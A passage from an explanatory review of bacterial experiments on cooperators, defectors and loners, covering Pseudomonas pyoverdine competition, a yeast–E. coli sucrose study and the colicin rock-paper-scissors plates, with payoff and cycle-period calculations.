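| Cooperator against loner | 1.60 | 0.58 |
| Loner against defector | 1.24 | 1.62 |
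| Defector against cooperator | 2.6 | 0.8 (no significant difference) |

The iron-rich medium is the control, because no strain makes pyoverdine there. In this medium, the defector lost its advantage over the cooperator and the loner beat both, so two of the three steps of the cycle clearly depend on pyoverdine. The evidence that the loner's victory over the defector depends on pyoverdine is weaker, because the loner strain, ATCC 013, won by an even larger margin in this medium.

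Defectors grow poorly without pyoverdine. Alone in iron-poor medium, they reached less than a tenth of the loner's density in a day. But in the mixed culture, the loner gained only 24 per cent on them. Defectors therefore seem to grow better beside loners than alone, although a true loner would not affect them.

### Why the pyoverdine has to stay nearby

Inglis and colleagues estimated the cost of making pyoverdine at 0.197 of its benefit. The loner's pyoverdine was 0.74 times as effective as the cooperator's, and they assumed that making it had the same cost. The payoff is then 1 − 0.197 = 0.803 under full cooperation, 0.74 − 0.197 = 0.543 for a loner, and 0 for defectors on their own, which is the order the loner game requires.

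In their model, a cooperator keeps a fraction k of its pyoverdine and releases the rest. The cells in its neighbourhood share a fraction q of what it releases, and the whole population shares the remainder. From these payoffs, a cooperator earns more than a defector when

k + (1 − k)qm > c,

where c is the cost and m is the average of 1/S, with S the number of cells in the neighbourhood that can use the pyoverdine. Loners can't use it, so they raise m, just as they make the groups smaller in a public goods game.

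The measured value of k was 0.05, so qm must exceed 0.155. Since m cannot exceed 1, loners can help only if more than about 15 per cent of the released pyoverdine stays in the neighbourhood. If all of it stays among ten cells, cooperators gain on defectors once loners make up more than 35 per cent of the population. If it spreads evenly through the culture, loners cannot help at any density.

Inglis and colleagues infer from the survival of the cooperators that some of the pyoverdine stayed close to the cells that made it, but they did not measure how far it spread. In a dense culture, it may reach another cell before it gets far, or shaking may create tiny patches in which neighbours stay together. The experiment was well mixed in the sense that relatives did not live side by side, but the sharing was probably still local.

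Cooperators should replace loners more easily here than in the standard game, because a cooperator surrounded by loners still benefits from its own pyoverdine and earns 0.803, whereas a player without partners in the standard game earns only σ. But the review *Forging the iron‐net* notes that when two strains cannot use each other's siderophores (iron-gathering molecules such as pyoverdine), the one with the larger starting population may win. The pairwise contests between cooperators and loners started with equal amounts of both, so they do not show that a few cooperators can displace many loners.

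### Ten days with and without loners

In the main experiment, Inglis and colleagues compared 12 communities of cooperators and defectors with 12 that also contained loners. They moved a tenth of each culture to fresh iron-poor medium every day for 10 days, or about 50 generations. Defectors displaced the cooperators in 11 of the 12 communities without loners, while all three strains survived in all 12 communities with loners.

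In shorter, five-day experiments with each pair of strains, cooperators displaced loners, loners displaced defectors, and defectors gained on cooperators, as expected.

Inglis and colleagues also report cyclical shifts in the shares of the three strains. Ten days is probably too short for a complete cycle, though. The pairwise contests give the daily rates at which defectors displace cooperators (u = ln 2.6), loners displace defectors (v = ln 1.24) and cooperators displace loners (w = ln 1.60). If these rates also hold when all three strains are present, the simple equations for cyclic dominance give a period of

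2π√((u + v + w)/(uvw)) ≈ 26 days

for small swings, and longer for wide ones. The experiment is thus much better evidence that loners keep cooperators alive than that the community cycles again and again.

### New defectors

The bacteria's strategies changed during these experiments through mutation. By day five, mutants that made at most 75 per cent of the normal amount of pyoverdine had appeared among the cooperators in every two-strain community. These mutants and the original defectors displaced the cooperators. Such mutants also appeared in the communities with loners but were significantly rarer, and cooperators with normal production were about six times as common as in the communities without loners.

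The loners also produced "loner-defectors", which make little of the loners' pyoverdine and may exploit the loners that still make it. The original game has no such threat because its loners take a fixed payment that others cannot share, whereas ATCC 013 makes a public good that others of its kind can use.

In pairwise contests, loner-defectors beat loners with a relative fitness of 1.65. But their relative fitness against cooperators was only 0.10, so their numbers relative to cooperators fell by 90% in a day. Inglis and colleagues then put all four types together in six communities for five days. The loner-defectors declined sharply and died out in three of the communities, while cooperators, defectors and loners persisted.

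Their model suggests that the outcome depends on the cost of pyoverdine. If the cost is low, cooperators take over. If it is intermediate, loner-defectors die out and the other three types cycle. If it is high, only the two kinds of defector remain.

### A similar experiment with the opposite result

In *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling (2018) combined PAO1, defectors (a non-producing mutant of PAO1) and 59.20, another producer, which makes the same type of pyoverdine as Inglis and colleagues' loner. In pairs, the defectors displaced PAO1, and 59.20 displaced the defectors. But when all three were together, 59.20 took over in all six cultures. When the roles were reversed, with PAO1 as the loner and 59.20 competing with its own defectors, PAO1 took over in all six.

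Stilwell and colleagues suggest that the burden of making pyoverdine, or the amount that producers share or keep, was unsuitable for the loner effect. The cooperators' advantage over loners may also have been too small. Without defectors, PAO1 and 59.20 both survived the six-day test in most broth cultures. If neither producer could quickly displace the other, defectors could eliminate the cooperators before they recovered. The result fits the pattern in the simulations, where loners win if cooperators die out first.

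The loner effect appeared in one experiment but not in another with similar strains, which suggests that a second producer is not enough to create it. The payoffs also have to fall in the right range, and few microbial experiments have tested that range.

### Other competitors that act partly like loners

A competitor can help cooperators without completing a cycle. In *Competition between species can stabilize public-goods cooperation within a species*, Celiker and Gore (2012) grew yeast on sucrose. Cooperating yeast cells make an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars, while defecting cells do not. About 99 per cent of these sugars drift away to other cells.

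Celiker and Gore started with yeast populations that were 10 per cent cooperators. After 10 days, that share had risen to about 14 per cent in pure cultures and about 45 per cent in cultures that also contained the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria could not use sucrose but could grow on arabinose, a sugar that the yeast could not use. They limited the density of the yeast, which made the small share of sugar that cooperators keep more important. The bacteria also consumed some of the sugar that the yeast released, which a true loner would not do. A mutant bacterium that took up much less of this sugar still helped cooperators, though somewhat less.

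When Celiker and Gore changed the medium to let the competing bacteria grow denser, the share of cooperators among the yeast rose faster, but the total amount of yeast fell. At the highest bacterial density, the yeast died out. Too many permanent loners on a lattice have a similar drawback.

Defectors can also keep a loner-like species alive. *Cheating Fosters Species Co-Existence in Well-Mixed Bacterial Communities* (Inglis, Leinweber and Kümmerli, 2017) reports that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and the weaker competitor *Burkholderia cenocepacia* could not coexist when they competed for iron, but did when the culture also contained *Pseudomonas* defectors, which held back the *Pseudomonas* cooperators. This supports the idea that defectors prevent cooperators from eliminating loners, rather than that loners rescue cooperators.

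Natural communities contain many of the types needed for the cycle. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) found that bacteria that don't produce pyoverdine often live beside producers in soil and ponds, and that the producers make different types of it. But the non-producers carry genes for several receptors and can exploit more than one type of pyoverdine. A defector that can use the loner's pyoverdine as well as the cooperator's is less likely to decline when loners spread, so the cycle may be harder to maintain outside the laboratory.

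### Three strains on a surface

The experiments with loner strains used mixed cultures, so they cannot show the effect of a lattice. Inglis and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002), who used three strains of *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces colicin, a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain survives the toxin and grows faster than the producer because it does not make colicin. The sensitive strain grows faster than the resistant one because resistance interferes with nutrient uptake.

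Kerr and colleagues placed droplets of the three strains on plates in a pattern of 31 points. Every day, they pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the arrangement of the bacteria. All three strains survived for the full week, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed the resistant strain advancing into areas of producers, and the producers advancing into areas of the sensitive strain.

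In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and then the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The same happened on plates when Kerr and colleagues pressed them onto the velvet several times at different angles, which mixed the bacteria. To coexist, the strains therefore needed not only a surface but also the same neighbours from day to day, much as cooperators do in the lattice prisoner's dilemma.

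### Whether the sensitive strain is a loner

*Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* (Lissens, Joos and colleagues, 2022) describes the colicin producer as a cooperator, the resistant strain as a cheater and the sensitive strain as a loner. The toxin can count as a public good because removing competitors benefits every surviving cell. The strains also displace one another in the same order as in the loner game.

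The payoffs differ, however, because a loner's income is fixed, whereas a sensitive cell is more likely to die when producers are near. In a simulation by Kerr and colleagues, a sensitive cell dies with probability 0.25 at each update if none of its eight neighbours is a producer, and 0.34 if one is. A producer dies with probability 0.33, so a single neighbouring producer is enough to reverse the sensitive cell's advantage.

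The sensitive strain also does not protect producers by making groups smaller. The benefit producers provide is killing sensitive cells, so the toxin is useless without them. The experiment supports the claim that local spread can preserve a rock-paper-scissors community, but it does not test whether opting out helps cooperators.

The difference also explains why mixing had opposite effects in the two experiments. According to Inglis and colleagues, a rare toxin producer in a mixed culture gains nothing from killing because unrelated cells take up the space it clears, while on a surface its own relatives can move in. A pyoverdine producer gets some of the benefit itself, so it can do well without relatives nearby if loners keep other users away.

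### From growing bacteria to imitating players

Bacteria growing on a surface spread locally, as strategies do when players on a lattice copy their neighbours. A dividing cell can fill the space next to it, and a copied strategy takes over an adjacent site. Both processes create clusters, so researchers can use bacteria to test whether local spread keeps three strategies from rising and falling at the same time everywhere.

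Experiments with bacteria cannot test whether players compare payoffs or how often they copy a neighbour who earns the same or less. Whether cooperators survive in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma can depend on these details. Bacteria also share molecules with many cells at once, so they do not play separate games with four fixed partners.

Bacterial loners may matter less to cooperation when populations are spatially structured. Stilwell and colleagues grew both of their producers with both kinds of defector in compost for six weeks. The bacteria kept more of their ability to gather iron in still compost than in shaken compost, although PAO1 became dominant in both. Structure therefore helped maintain cooperation but did not preserve both types of producer. On agar plates, 59.20 disappeared whether or not defectors were present.

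Nobody seems to have grown Inglis and colleagues' three strains on an undisturbed surface. Such an experiment could compare undisturbed plates with and without ATCC 013, and include plates that are mixed daily. If cooperators survived on the undisturbed plates only when ATCC 013 was present, that would be the first direct evidence from living organisms that loners protect cooperators beyond what clustering does. If they survived equally well without ATCC 013, clustering would be enough to sustain a strain that loses that much fitness by making pyoverdine, and the experiment would need a strain that loses more.
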